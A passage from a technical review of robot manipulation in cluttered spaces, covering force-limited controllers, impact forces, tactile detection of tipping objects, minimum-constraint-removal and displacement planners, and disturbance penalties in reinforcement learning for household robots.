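‖Δx − J_hΔθ‖²,

where Δx is the desired movement of the hand and J_h is the hand's own Jacobian. For every contact, it keeps the predicted change in force within

−r ≤ Δfᵢ ≤ min(r, F − fᵢ).

This problem is a quadratic program because it has a quadratic quantity to minimise and linear constraints. Computers can solve small quadratic programs many times per second. Further constraints keep the joints within their range, and an extra term discourages sudden changes of torque.

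Jain and colleagues call F the "don't care" threshold. Forces below F add nothing to the quantity the controller minimises, so if F is 5 N, a 4 N push is as good as a 1 N push. The other constant, r, limits how much any force may change in one step. With F = 5 N and r = 1 N, a contact force of 3 N may grow by 1 N in the next step, but a force of 4.8 N may grow by only 0.2 N.

The model is approximate, so a force can still exceed F. The controller then forbids any further predicted increase at that contact and adds a term that favours reducing the force. The arm often has several ways to move its hand forward, and the quadratic program picks one that doesn't press harder on the obstacle. Jain and colleagues observed the arm pressing against a soft object until the force became too high and then pivoting around it, although nobody had programmed the manoeuvre.

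The final limit is a higher force threshold. If the force at any contact exceeds it, the controller stops changing the target posture and the attempt counts as a failure. This keeps the arm from pushing harder, but it doesn't remove the force, because the joint springs still pull the arm towards the last target.

### Results in simulation

Jain and colleagues ran 2,420 simulated trials with a three-joint arm that moved in a horizontal plane. The arm had to reach a random point among 0 to 20 fixed cylinders and 0 to 20 movable ones, scattered over about a quarter of a square metre. Each movable cylinder slid when pushed with about 2 N. The "don't care" threshold was 5 N and the stopping threshold was 100 N.

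The baseline had the same soft joints and also headed straight for the goal, but it used touch only to stop when the contact force reached 100 N. To estimate the best possible success rate, Jain and colleagues gave an ordinary motion planner a complete map with the movable cylinders removed. The estimate may be too high, because a real arm can't always push every movable object out of the way.

| | One reach | Up to six reaches | Baseline | Estimated optimum |
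|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 78.6% | 91.1% | 30.5% | 98.2% |
| Average maximum force | 13.3 N | 20.1 N | 72.0 N | n/a |
| Average contact force | 5.9 N | 3.8 N | 28.6 N | n/a |

The baseline's joints were just as soft, so the difference between 30.5% and 78.6% comes from using touch to steer. With touch, the arm was only slightly slower, averaging 4.3 cm per second in successful trials against the baseline's 4.9.

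The average maximum contact force was more than twice the 5 N threshold in single reaches and four times the threshold when the arm could retry, perhaps because each further attempt is another chance for a large force to occur. The threshold is therefore a target that the largest force in a run can exceed, but it controls the typical force quite well. In another 100 simulated scenes, each run with five different thresholds, the median contact force rose almost linearly with the threshold, with a correlation of at least 0.998. An engineer can therefore lower the threshold to make contact gentler, but the maximum force matters more than the median for an object that a single hard push would break.

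### Results on a physical robot

Contact forces came closer to the threshold in the physical trials. In one set, the robot reached into plastic foliage with fixed blocks of wood hidden in it. A sleeve with 384 pressure sensors, each 9 mm square, covered its forearm, and a force sensor at the wrist measured contact on the rest. The robot tried to reach five goals from four positions each. The threshold was again 5 N, but the stopping threshold was 15 N.

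The controller reached three of the five goals and the baseline reached one. The controller never exceeded 15 N in its 20 attempts, while the baseline did in 19 of 20. The average maximum force was 5.5 N for the controller and 14.5 N for the baseline, but the baseline's average is a poor measure of how hard it would have pushed, because each attempt ended at around 15 N. Some goals may have been impossible to reach, since Jain and colleagues generated them automatically and a goal could lie inside a block.

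In another set of trials, a robot arm with seven joints reached among upright rods that measured the force on them. The controller succeeded in all five trials and the baseline in three. This comparison favours the controller, because the baseline had to start from positions where the controller had already succeeded.

On the same apparatus, Jain and colleagues marked a cylinder of space as fragile and lowered the threshold there to 2 N, keeping it at 5 N elsewhere. In a single trial, the arm reached its goal and pressed more lightly inside the cylinder than outside it. The robot can thus touch a glass more gently than a carton, provided it is given the glass's location.

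These experiments show that a robot can keep its forces fairly low in clutter, but they do not test the assumption that light contact is harmless to an object standing loose on a shelf. The simulated cylinders could slide in a plane but could not fall over. The physical trials used rods, leaves, wooden blocks, a concrete block and a pillow.

### Where the force acts

The total force can be misleading, and Jain and colleagues give two examples. An arm wedged between two objects may press hard on both, but the opposing forces cancel and the joint sensors measure nothing unusual. In the shelf scene, a gripper that has jammed the carton against one wall and the glass against the other could squeeze each with 20 N while a force sensor in the wrist reads zero.

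In the other example, an arm that leans into tall grass can spread a large force over many stalks, while the same force may snap a single thin branch. The two cases differ in pressure, which is force divided by area. A force of 5 N produces a pressure of about 62 kilopascals on one 9 mm sensor, but only 2 kilopascals when spread over a 5 cm square.

The effect of a limit of "5 N per contact" depends on what counts as one contact. In the simulation and on the forearm sleeve, each small sensor counted as a separate contact, so an object that pressed on ten sensors could receive close to 50 N without breaking the limit. With the upright rods, all the contact between one link of the arm and one rod counted as a single force, which makes the same 5 N limit much stricter when the contact is broad.

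Brouwer and colleagues, whose robot retrieved red objects from a packed cabinet shelf, set two limits on contact force. One applies to the net force on the tool, which the robot estimates from its joint torques. The other applies to the highest force on any single touch sensor, which predicts damage better. They kept the net limit because the touch sensors covered only part of the robot.

To choose the limits, they drove the robot into a plastic cup and a cardboard tea box until the cup cracked or the box buckled or tore. They ran three trials with each object, averaged the highest forces and rounded up, which gave 26 N for the net force and 6 N for the peak. These limits are unusual in being based on actual damage, but they have no safety margin. Because each limit is an average rounded up, at least one of the six trials must have ended in damage at or below it.

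A learned policy with access to both kinds of force reading stayed within the limits far better than one without. Brouwer and colleagues counted how often a force exceeded its limit and the tool moved less than half a centimetre in the next 0.8 seconds. Over 40 trials for each policy, this happened 412 times without force readings and 22 times with them. The policy with the readings also succeeded 80% more often.

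### Jams

A spring model works best when a contact's stiffness stays roughly constant, but stiffness varies on a crowded shelf because objects can jam. Killpack and Kemp (2013), in *Fast reaching in clutter while regulating forces using model predictive control*, note that this is why soft joints alone can't keep forces low.

*Tactile-Informed Action Primitives Mitigate Jamming in Dense Clutter* (Brouwer, Citron and colleagues, 2024) measured how much jamming hinders reaching through clutter. A finger-like tool had to reach the back of a cabinet full of loose objects weighing 143 to 570 g, with horizontal forces limited to 15 N. Reaching in a straight line succeeded in 8% of 25 physical scenes. Adding a side-to-side wriggle, called burrowing, raised this to 72%. Reaching with a scooping movement, repeated at intervals to push the obstacle aside, succeeded in 56%.

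Their best method used force readings to choose between wriggling and scooping. The tool starts to wriggle when the force exceeds 5 N, and it scoops if the force reaches 10 N and progress has nearly stopped. This method succeeded about ten times as often as straight-line reaching. It uses force as a cue to change the movement, whereas a robot that only limited how hard it pressed would have remained stuck.

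The tool also scoops when a light force, between 0.5 and 7.5 N, has acted on its tip for two seconds or more. Such a contact usually means that the tool is pushing an object towards the back of the cabinet, where it may jam later. This complicates the idea that contact below a certain force can be ignored, because a light push does no damage at the time but can use up free space that the robot will need a few seconds later.

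### Impacts

During a slow push, friction determines the force on a sliding object, and speed hardly matters. In a collision, the force depends on how fast the robot is moving, how heavy it is and how much the surfaces give. If two bodies meet at speed v and the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness k, the greatest force is

F = v√(mk), where m = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂)

and m₁ and m₂ are the two masses.

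Suppose the gripper and the part of the arm that moves with it act like a mass of 2 kg, and the side of the half-kilogram carton deflects 1 mm for every 10 N. Then the effective mass m is 0.4 kg, the stiffness k is 10,000 newtons per metre, and the peak force F is about 63 N for each metre per second of speed. The peak is 2.7 N at 4.3 cm per second, the average speed in Jain and colleagues' simulation, and 22 N at 35 cm per second. To keep it below 5 N, the gripper has to hit the carton at less than 8 cm per second.

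Feedback comes too late to limit the force of the impact. In this example, the force peaks 10 milliseconds after the first touch, and a controller that runs at 50 to 100 steps per second can take at most one reading by then. Soft joints don't help much either, because the mass of the moving arm causes the impact before the joint springs stretch. The robot therefore has to slow down before it makes contact, so limiting force in unknown clutter also requires limiting speed.

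Jain and colleagues' controller ignores the arm's inertia, which they consider reasonable for slow movement. Killpack and Kemp added inertia to the model, made the controller plan several steps ahead, and limited joint speeds to soften unexpected impacts. In simulation, the arm reached its goal up to twice as fast as before, with contact forces still near the chosen threshold.

A robot can also choose its speed from a prediction of the impact. *Impact-Aware Task-Space Quadratic-Programming Control* (2020) tested this on the humanoid robot HRP-4, which had to hit a concrete wall as fast as it safely could. The desired speed was 0.8 metres per second, but the controller calculated that this was infeasible, and the hand hit the wall at 0.35 metres per second. The contact force still jumped by 137 N. The robot stayed within its mechanical limits, which are much higher than those of a carton or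 a glass.

A limit on impulse, which is force multiplied by time, does little to prevent such blows. Brouwer and colleagues multiplied their limits of 26 N for net force and 6 N for peak force by the 0.8 seconds that a policy needs to react, so the robot failed a trial at 20.8 newton-seconds for net force or 4.8 for peak force. A blow lasting a hundredth of a second would have to average 480 N to reach 4.8 newton-seconds. The 25 N strike that slid the carton 3 cm in the earlier comparison delivers only about 0.25 newton-seconds, so this limit would permit it.

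### Recent work on whole-arm touch

Few robots have sensors over the whole arm, but their number is growing. *No Need to Look!* (2025) describes an arm covered in sensitive skin that finds objects without a camera. The arm sweeps the workspace with its whole surface, then uses its end to locate each object more precisely before grasping it. The paper also cites earlier work in which Albini and colleagues covered a Baxter robot with more than 3,000 sensors and had it reach a goal through unknown obstacles.

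Madan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TACTIC*, developed a controller for tasks in which the arm presses on things along its whole length, such as turning over a patient in bed. Their arm carries 22 touch sensors. The controller samples 100 possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and favours the cheapest. As in Jain and colleagues' work, it models each contact as a spring and charges nothing below a safe-force limit. Above the limit, the cost grows with the square of the excess:

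cost = average of max(0, F̂ᵢ − F_safe)²,

where F̂ᵢ is the predicted force at sensor i. If a sensor already exceeds the limit, the controller also replaces any sampled movement that would press further into that contact with the nearest one that would not.

The main addition is a learned model that uses camera images, touch and joint positions to predict when new contacts will form. A spring model can't do this because it covers only the contacts the arm already has. In a simulated maze of cylinders that the arm often could not cross without contact, the full controller succeeded in 87.2% of trials. The rate fell to 43.6% with the geometric model alone, 64.1% with the learned model alone, and 72.1% without touch sensors.

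Even the full controller exceeded the safe force in an average of 39 time steps per simulated trial, against 55 without touch sensors. In a physical version of the maze with moving cylinders, it succeeded in three of five trials and exceeded the limit in about 70 time steps per trial. A human expert steering the same arm succeeded every time but exceeded the limit in about 97 time steps per trial. A policy trained to imitate the expert never exceeded the limit, but it usually avoided the maze by coming in from above, and it succeeded in only two trials. Five trials are too few to rank the methods. Madan and colleagues say that their controller offers no formal safety guarantee. Thirteen years after Jain and colleagues' paper, controllers working in clutter still usually approach the force limit and sometimes exceed it.

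### Watching how the object moves

Thomasson and colleagues argue against using force as a measure of safety. A force that slides one object harmlessly aside may topple another, so they propose that the robot judge a contact by the movement it causes. Their method sorts contacts into three groups: the object slides, which they count as safe; it tips, which they count as unsafe; or it does not move, in which case pushing harder could damage something. They treat any object that needs more than 20 N to move as immovable.

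The robot makes this judgment from a touch sensor on the back of its hand, without identifying the object. If the object is immovable, the pressure on the sensor climbs steeply. Tipping is harder to detect, but the sensor's curve helps. The sensor curves gently vertically, with a radius of 372 mm, so the patch of contact travels down the curve as an object leans away. For a tilt of θ radians, it travels 372θ mm. The sensing elements are about 5 mm apart, so a tilt of only 0.8° moves the patch from one element to the next.

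The speed of the patch also matters. Thomasson and colleagues classify the contact as tipping if the patch moves between 1 and 5 mm for each millimetre the hand advances. For small tilts, an object touched at a height of h mm leans by about x/h radians when the hand advances x mm, so the patch moves 372/h mm per millimetre of advance, or 3.7 mm at a height of 100 mm.

They tested the method on five simple boxes and cylinders and eight kitchen products. The hand pushed each object 60 times at 1 cm per second: 20 times with it standing free, 20 with a placemat's edge in its way to make it tip, and 20 with it against a wall. The classifier was right in 98% of the trials with simple objects and 92% of those with kitchen products.

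With kitchen products, the classifier's most common error was mistaking tipping for sliding, which is dangerous. This happened 18 times, 14 of them with two products. One was a bag of coffee grounds, which gave way under the sensor, so the contact patch stayed in place. The other was a lemonade bottle with hollows in its sides, where the patch sometimes moved up instead of down. In a few trials with simple boxes, the box tipped sideways over a corner, which the sensor could not detect.

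In the experiment, the classifier labelled pushes that the hand made along fixed paths. The robot did not change course when an object began to tip, which was left to future work. With ten readings per second, a hand moving at 1 cm per second advances 1 mm between readings, which should leave some time to stop, but at 10 cm per second it would advance 1 cm.

Force and movement also complement each other. A force limit applies from the first moment of contact, but it must be set to suit the object. Movement shows directly whether pushing is causing a problem, but only after the object has started to move. A robot could press gently until the object moves and then continue only if the object slides.

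### The limit on the shelf

Sliding the carton in the shelf scene takes about 2 N, so a 5 N limit allows the push if the gripper makes contact slowly. With the same friction, the limit allows sliding any single object up to about 1.3 kg. This includes most of the kitchen products that Thomasson and colleagues tested, but not their 2 kg lemonade.

Pushing a row of objects takes more force than pushing one. Two such cartons, one behind the other, need 3.9 N together, and three need 5.9 N, so the robot would stop in front of a row of three even though it could safely move each carton by itself. If the carton reaches the side wall before the gap is 3 cm wider, the force rises to 5 N and the gripper stops, as it should.

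The wine glass tips at about 0.5 N when pushed at the height where the gripper touches it. A limit of 5 N is ten times too high to protect it, and even the 2 N that Jain and colleagues used for their fragile region is four times too high. Lowering the limit to 0.4 N everywhere would protect the glass, but then the robot could not move the carton. The two objects need separate limits, so the robot has to distinguish between them.

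The robot also needs sensors good enough to enforce the lower force limit. The skin on Thomasson and colleagues' robot hand is sensitive enough, since it can detect 0.06 N from a narrow probe. The touch sensors on Brouwer and colleagues' retrieval tool can't distinguish changes below about 0.5 N from noise, and the estimate from its joint torques needs about 3.3 N. Madan and colleagues' controller treats anything up to 2 N as no contact. With most of this equipment, the glass would be falling before the robot detected the contact, so the robot should stay clear of the glass and get all 3 cm from the carton.

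## Limiting how many objects move, and how far

A robot that never presses harder than 5 N can still rearrange a whole shelf with many light pushes. To prevent this, an engineer can limit how many objects the robot moves or how far it moves them. The roboticist Kris Hauser turned both ideas into planning problems. Minimum constraint removal is the problem of finding the smallest set of obstacles whose removal would open a path. Minimum constraint displacement, the subject of Hauser's *Minimum Constraint Displacement Motion Planning* (2013), is the problem of finding the smallest total movement of obstacles that would open one.

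### The fewest objects to remove

Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2026), in *Graph-Based Heuristics for Minimum Constraint Removal in Cluttered Robot Motion Planning*, state the removal problem in terms of configurations. Let O be the set of objects, s the arm's starting configuration and g its goal. The task is to find the subset S of O that solves

minimise |S| subject to: some continuous path from s to g collides with no object outside S,

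where |S| is the number of objects in S. If a collision-free path already exists, the answer is 0.

To solve this, a program divides the arm's configurations into cells, so that the arm collides with the same objects everywhere in a cell, and lists those objects for each cell. It scores a path by the number of different objects listed for the cells the path crosses, and a lower score is better. An object counts once however often the arm runs into it, because the robot only has to remove it once.

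With this way of counting, a path search can miss the path that hits the fewest objects if it keeps only the best route to each cell, as such searches usually do. Suppose the arm can reach the middle of a shelf by colliding either with a mug or with a jug and a tray. The search would keep the route through the mug because it hits only one object. But if the jug and the tray also block the rest of the way, that route ends up hitting three objects, while the other still hits two. This happens easily with an arm, since a jug can obstruct the elbow early in a reach and the hand later on.

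An exact search therefore has to store several lists of removed objects for the same cell. It extends the shortest lists first and drops a list only if it contains another list for that cell. With 25 objects there are about 34 million possible lists per cell, although the search never generates most of them. Thomas and colleagues point out that an ordinary shortest-path algorithm is enough if every obstacle forms one connected region without holes and no two regions overlap, because each region then adds 1 to the length of any path through it. On a crowded shelf, however, the regions overlap because the arm can hit two objects at once.

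### How hard the search is

The removal problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every case in a manageable time as the number of objects grows. Erickson and LaValle (2013), in *A Simple, but NP-Hard, Motion Planning Problem*, proved NP-hardness for a robot moving in a plane among convex polygons. Eiben, Gemmell and colleagues (2018), in *Improved Results for Minimum Constraint Removal*, proved it for upright rectangles and for line segments.

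The problem is easier when the obstacles are connected regions in a plane. According to *Removing Connected Obstacles in the Plane is FPT* (2020), the running time then grows very rapidly only with the number of obstacles to remove, not with the number present. *Point Separation and Obstacle Removal by Finding and Hitting Odd Cycles* (2022) cites an approximation algorithm for the same setting that removes at most a fixed multiple of the minimum number of obstacles. These results don't carry over to an arm with more than two joints, because its configuration space has more than two dimensions.

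Thomas and colleagues (2023) appear to be wrong that a problem with n obstacles in a plane can be solved in polynomial time whenever the answer is below (n + 1)/3. Their proof bounds the number of search states by nᵅ, where α is the largest answer allowed, but this is polynomial only if α stays fixed as n grows. The more exact formula in the same proof gives up to 60 million sets of objects for 30 obstacles with an answer of up to 10, and up to about 8 quadrillion for 60 obstacles with an answer of up to 20.

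In practice, the problem is easier when only a few objects need to move. A shelf with 25 objects has only 326 subsets of two or fewer, so a program could delete each subset in turn and run an ordinary planner on what remains. The planner may still time out on a subset that would have worked.

Researchers have also adapted the problem to robot arms. *Tradeoffs in the Computation of Minimum Constraint Removal Paths for Manipulation Planning* (Krontiris and Bekris, 2017) uses it to identify the objects an arm has to clear before it can handle a target. Thomas and colleagues' 2026 method searches outwards from the start and the goal at the same time. After each step, it lists the objects at the edge of each search and deletes those on both lists. When the start and the goal become connected, the deleted objects form a candidate set. The method then starts again, leaving those objects out of later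 candidates, and finally searches each candidate for a smaller set that still opens a path.

The last step matters because a program that kept only the smallest candidate could miss the best answer. In an example with nine round obstacles, the program finds one candidate with five objects and another with four, and the best answer is a pair from the candidate with five.

The method found the smallest possible set of objects in three of six test problems and chose at most 31% more objects than necessary in the others. It was 3.4 to 33.7 times faster than exact search. In one of the problems, a four-joint arm had to grasp an object in clutter.

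| | Exact search | 2026 method | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to remove | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Search time | 903.6 s | 26.8 s | 0.6 s |
| Time to plan reaches to those objects | not reported | 3.8 s | 84.2 s |
| Total | not reported | 30.6 s | 84.7 s |

Greedy search keeps only the shortest list for each cell, the shortcut that fails in the mug example. It was by far the fastest search, but it was slower overall because the robot then had to plan a reach to seven objects instead of two.

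The search times don't include building the cells, which every method received already built. For a seven-joint arm in steps of 10°, building them would require checking 78 billion combinations of joint angles, so the new method speeds up only part of the work. It also has no guarantee of how close its answer is to the best one.

### The least total movement

Removal treats a nudge of 1 cm and a trip to the other end of the kitchen as the same thing. Displacement measures the difference. Thomas and Mastrogiovanni (2022), in *Minimum Displacement Motion Planning for Movable Obstacles*, define the problem as finding a path and a displacement dᵢ for each object i that

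minimise w_x · (path length) + w_d · Σ cᵢ(dᵢ),

where cᵢ(dᵢ) is the cost of moving object i, for example the distance in centimetres, and w_x and w_d are weights. The path has to run from the start to the goal and miss every object in its new position. The displaced objects also must not overlap one another. Hauser's version lacks this last condition, according to Thomas and Mastrogiovanni, so it may put two objects in the same place.

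On a full shelf, that condition can add a lot to the total displacement. In one test, an L-shaped robot had to cross a floor covered with obstacles. The program first estimated a total of 7.53 units, counting only overlaps with the robot. After it had also separated the obstacles from one another and from the rest of the path, the total was 12.12.

Minimizing displacement is at least as hard as minimizing removals, because removal is the special case in which each object either stays put or disappears and adds 1 to the total. Hauser's planner samples robot configurations and obstacle displacements at random, and its best solution approaches the optimum as it runs longer. It handled up to a hundred obstacles.

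Thomas and Mastrogiovanni's program plans in two stages. It first plans a path that can pass through objects, with a penalty for overlap. It covers the robot and the objects with circles, and the overlap of two circles is the sum of their radii minus the distance between their centres. For example, if a gripper of radius 5.5 cm passes an object of radius 4.5 cm with their centres 7 cm apart, they overlap by 3 cm, so the object has to move at least 3 cm. In the second stage, the program moves each object by its largest overlap. If the object would then hit something else, the program tries positions slightly further out until it finds a free one.

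An exact solution takes longer. *Computational Tradeoff in Minimum Obstacle Displacement Planning for Robot Navigation* (Thomas, Ferro and colleagues, 2023) formulates the problem with four yes-or-no variables for each obstacle at each time step, one for each side on which the robot might pass. With 17 obstacles, finding the optimal solution took 321 seconds. Splitting the journey into shorter stretches and solving them one at a time took 25 seconds, but the result was 24% worse than the optimum, because the best choice for one stretch can be bad for the whole journey. In the paper's example, one route requires moving obstacle A by 2 units and later B by 2 units, while the other requires moving only C, by 3 units. Optimizing the first stretch alone leads to moving A, for a total of 4 units.

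*Locally Optimal Solutions to Constraint Displacement Problems via Path-Obstacle Overlaps* (Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto, 2025) presents a newer version of the two-stage method. It replaces the trial positions with an optimisation that can slide and turn an object at the same time, which helps with long objects that only need to swing aside. Changing the penalty on overlaps makes the program favour either moving few objects or keeping the movement small. Its solutions are only locally optimal, so better ones may exist.

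Moving fewer objects and reducing total movement are different goals. In one of Thomas and Mastrogiovanni's scenes, a path that displaced seven obstacles had a total displacement of 1.32, while a path that displaced ten had a total of 1.05. A household robot might reasonably prefer to move fewer objects if each extra one is another chance of an accident, and to reduce total movement if the owner wants to find things where they were.

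### Both problems on the shelf

In the shelf scene, the minimum number of objects to remove is one. Removing the carton, which is 9 cm wide, leaves a gap of at least 17 cm, and removing the glass, whose base is 7 cm wide, leaves at least 15 cm. Either gap is enough for an 11 cm gripper, so under this criterion removing the glass is as good a solution as removing the carton.

The total displacement is 3 cm whether the robot moves only the carton, only the glass, or each by part of the distance, so this measure also doesn't favor any option.

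Squaring the overlaps before adding them up, as both two-stage methods do, makes this worse. If the robot overlaps the carton by 3 cm and misses the glass, the sum of squares is 9. If it overlaps each by 1.5 cm, the sum is only 4.5. Other things being equal, the planner therefore steers between the two objects and moves both.

Weights can correct the choice, but their effect depends on the form of the cost. With a plain sum of distances, any extra weight on the glass makes the robot move only the carton. With a sum of squared distances, a glass weighted nine times as heavily as the carton still moves 0.3 cm, while the carton moves 2.7 cm. No finite weight keeps the glass completely still, so an engineer who wants the robot to leave it alone has to declare it a fixed obstacle or use a cost without squares. Neither method supplies the weights, and Thomas and colleagues list object-specific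 costs as future work.

### Whether the robot can make the move

Neither method checks that the robot can carry out the solution. In the removal problem, "removing" an object means moving it out of the way, but the program doesn't compute where to put it or how to move it. The displacement programs do compute an object's new position, but Thomas and his various co-authors leave out mass and contact forces and assume that the robot can achieve any displacement, whatever kind of contact it requires. In Thomas and Mastrogiovanni's demonstration on a physical robot, a person steered the arms that moved the obstacles.

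Access to an object's sides matters more on a shelf than on an open floor. To shift a carton sideways, the gripper has to press on the side that faces the gap, and the gap is too narrow for the whole gripper. The gripper might be able to hook one fingertip around the carton's front edge and push, but this could turn the carton instead of sliding it. Removing the carton requires an empty place to put it, and a full shelf may not have one even when the carton has 3 cm to spare beside it.

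The answers are still useful as a first check. If the smallest removal set contains seven objects, asking for help may be better than clearing them. If it contains one, a slower planner that simulates pushes, like Saxena and Likhachev's, can be applied mainly to that object.

### Effort as a cost

Distance also doesn't reflect how hard an object is to move. In navigation among movable obstacles, where a robot pushes chairs or boxes aside to cross a room, planners are designed to limit the work the robot does as well as the number of objects it moves. Thomas and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that displacement is one of the two factors in work, which is force multiplied by distance.

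Minimising effort is sensible for a robot crossing a room. It leads the robot to push a chair rather than a loaded bookcase, which saves energy and probably does less damage to the floor.

On the shelf, minimising work would mean moving the wrong object, the glass. Sliding the carton 3 cm takes a force of about 2 N, or 0.059 joules of work, while sliding the lighter glass takes only 0.018 joules. If a benchmark divided the least work that would open the gap by the work the robot actually did, a robot that slid the glass aside would get a perfect score of 1, and one that carefully moved the carton would get 0.3. Tipping the glass over would probably take even less work, since its centre of mass has to rise by only about a centimetre before it falls.

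Effort, however, measures the burden on the robot, and fragile objects are often light. A score for shelf manipulation would need to measure what happened to the objects, with effort as a minor term at most.

### Disturbance in household tasks

All of these planners decide in advance which objects to move. A robot can also learn by trial and error and be penalized for whatever is out of place at the end. In *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (2021), Ni, Ehsani and colleagues tested this in simulated kitchens. A wheeled robot with one arm had to drive to an object, pick it up with a magnet and carry it to a given place within 200 steps. It received only depth images from its camera and the direction and distance to its current goal. Ni and colleagues trained it in 19 kitchens and tested it in five others, with kinds of objects it had not handled in training, such as eggs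 and pans.

Disturbance can be defined separately from collision, by comparing only each object's positions at the start and the end. A robot that bumps into a wall has collided with it but has not disturbed it, because the wall hasn't moved. Under this definition, a robot that pushes a chair out of the way and later puts it back has not disturbed the chair either.

They give three reasons for choosing disturbance. A simulator can compute it from object positions, without calculating contact forces. The robot's camera can detect that an object has moved, whereas many collisions leave no visible trace. And some tasks require the robot to move an object temporarily, which makes their measure a natural candidate for scenes where contact is necessary.

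Let dₜ be the sum, at step t, of the distances of all objects except the target from their starting places. Ni and colleagues replaced the ordinary task reward rₜ with

r′ₜ = rₜ + λ(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ),

where λ is a fixed positive number. If an object moves away from its starting place, dₜ rises and the robot loses reward. If the object moves back, the robot regains it.

Over a whole episode of T steps, the added terms are

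(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (d_T₋₁ − d_T).

In this telescoping sum, every value between the first and the last appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign and cancels, leaving d₀ − d_T. Nothing has moved at the start, so d₀ is zero and the total penalty is λd_T. The penalty depends only on where the objects end up, regardless of how they moved in between.

Ni and colleagues set λ to 15 per metre, so the penalty for leaving the carton 3 cm out of place would be 0.45. The penalty is the same whether the robot slides the carton slowly or strikes it. This removes the incentive to strike that a penalty per step of contact creates, but it adds no incentive to be gentle.

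The cancellation is exact only if a reward counts equally whenever it arrives. In training, Ni and colleagues multiplied the reward at step t by γᵗ, with γ = 0.99, so later rewards counted for less. Rearranging the sum then gives a total charge of

λ[γᵀd_T + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗdₜ],

where the sum runs over the steps before the last. The first term is still a charge on final displacement. The other works like rent, a small payment for every step that an object spends out of place. If the robot pushes the carton 3 cm aside at step 50 and returns it at step 100, it pays about 0.11 in all, roughly a quarter of the undiscounted charge for leaving it there. Discounting also makes late disturbances cheap. The same push at step 150, with no return, costs only 0.10.

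### Adding the penalty later

Ni and colleagues counted an episode as a success without disturbance if the robot completed the task and the final summed distance was below about 1 cm. Every policy in the table below was trained for 45 million frames, and each number is an average over five training runs.

| Training | Success | Success without disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 82.7% | 35.5% |
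| Disturbance penalty from the start | 18.0% | 10.5% |
| Task reward first, penalty added later | 80.1% | 46.5% |
| Constrained learning, multiplier starting at 1 | 30.8% | 15.2% |
| Constrained learning, multiplier starting at 15 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy trained only to complete the task disturbed something in more than half of its successful episodes. In one illustrated episode, such a policy pushed a coffee maker and a toaster off the counter while delivering a pot to the table.

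When the penalty applied from the start, the robot usually learned to pick up the target, collect the bonus for doing so, and end the episode before it could knock anything over. Ni and colleagues made 20 such training runs, some with extra prediction tasks, and in 16 of them the success rate stayed below 10%. In these failed runs, the robots picked up the target in 94.1% of episodes and then ended the episode about seven steps later.

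Ni and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages exploration. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a small penalty for contact was enough to make an unskilled learner stop attempting the task. The two-stage policy had the same reward in its second stage and did far better, so the poor result can't be because the task was impossible without incurring the penalty.

In the two-stage method, the robot trained for 20 million frames without the penalty and then for 25 million with it. The robot could already complete the task when the penalty was introduced, so stopping would have forfeited much more reward than it would have at the start of training. Compared with the policy trained for the task alone, success without disturbance rose by 11 percentage points, while overall success fell by less than three.

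The penalty made successful deliveries only modestly cleaner. The two-stage policy left nothing out of place in 58% of its successes, compared with 43% for the policy trained without a penalty. The policy penalized from the start also reached 58%, but it succeeded far less often. Delaying the penalty therefore mainly preserved the robot's ability to do the task, since its successes were about as clean either way.

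Ni and colleagues did not determine how many episodes required the robot to move something, so it is unknown how much of the movement was avoidable. In about 5% of test episodes, the robot moved an object and later returned it to roughly where it had been. It learned to do this without being programmed to.

Two additions helped a little. The robot often could not see what it was about to hit, so Ni and colleagues gave it extra actions for tilting its camera and rotating its arm. In the validation kitchens, this raised success without disturbance from 26.2% to 29.7% for the two-stage policy, which nearly always used its first step to look down. The researchers also trained the policy to predict whether an action would disturb something, which raised success without disturbance in the test kitchens from 46.5% to 47.1% with the two-stage method.

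### A constrained learner with a limit of zero

For comparison, Ni and colleagues trained a policy with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes that adjusts the penalty during training. Its constraint was

E[Σ γᵗ(dₜ − dₜ₋₁)] ≤ 0,

which is a cost limit of d = 0 on disturbance. The algorithm did much worse than the two-stage method, and when the multiplier started at 15 it never completed the task. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's known sensitivity to the starting value.

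The zero limit probably contributed too. By the same rearrangement as before, the left side of the constraint is the average of γᵀd_T + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗdₜ, in which no term can be negative. A policy therefore meets the limit only if it never moves any object except the target, even for a moment, so the constraint rules out the temporary displacement that Ni and colleagues meant to allow. As with any limit of zero, the multiplier never falls, so if it starts at 15, the penalty is never smaller than the one that caused most runs with a fixed penalty from the start to fail.

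The comparison is also uneven, because only the two-stage policy was trained for a period without any penalty. A constrained learner that started from the same trained policy, with a limit of a few centimetres instead of zero, might have done much better. The experiment is good evidence against imposing a zero limit on an untrained robot, but weaker evidence against constrained learning in general.

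### Where final distance misleads

Final distance has advantages over counting contacts. It includes objects the robot never touched, so if the carton pushes the glass, the glass's movement counts. It also doesn't count a forearm resting harmlessly against the carton. But because it depends only on where objects end up, it can miss accidents that barely change their final positions.

| Event | Final summed distance | Below the 1 cm threshold? |
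|---|---|---|
| The gripper cracks the glass without moving it | 0 cm | Yes |
| The glass falls to the floor and the robot puts it back | 0 cm | Yes |
| The robot moves the carton 3 cm and leaves it there | 3 cm | No |
| 25 objects shift by half a millimetre each | 1.25 cm | No |
| Ten objects shift by 3 cm each | 30 cm | No |
| One object shifts by 30 cm | 30 cm | No |

A measure based on position can't detect that a glass has cracked. Ni and colleagues note that breaking a virtual object carries no inherent penalty, and their sum doesn't add one. Such a measure also misses the force on a jammed carton, which the robot can press very hard without moving. A force limit guards against some of this damage.

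A glass that has fallen and been put back is harder to deal with, because measuring only final distance lets the robot move objects and return them, but also hides the fall. One remedy is to record each object's largest distance from its starting place during the episode, as well as its final distance. A carton that moved 3 cm aside and returned would have a largest distance of 3 cm, while a glass that fell to the floor would have one of a metre or so. This would not catch a glass that toppled on the shelf and that the robot stood back up, since its centre would move only several centimetres.

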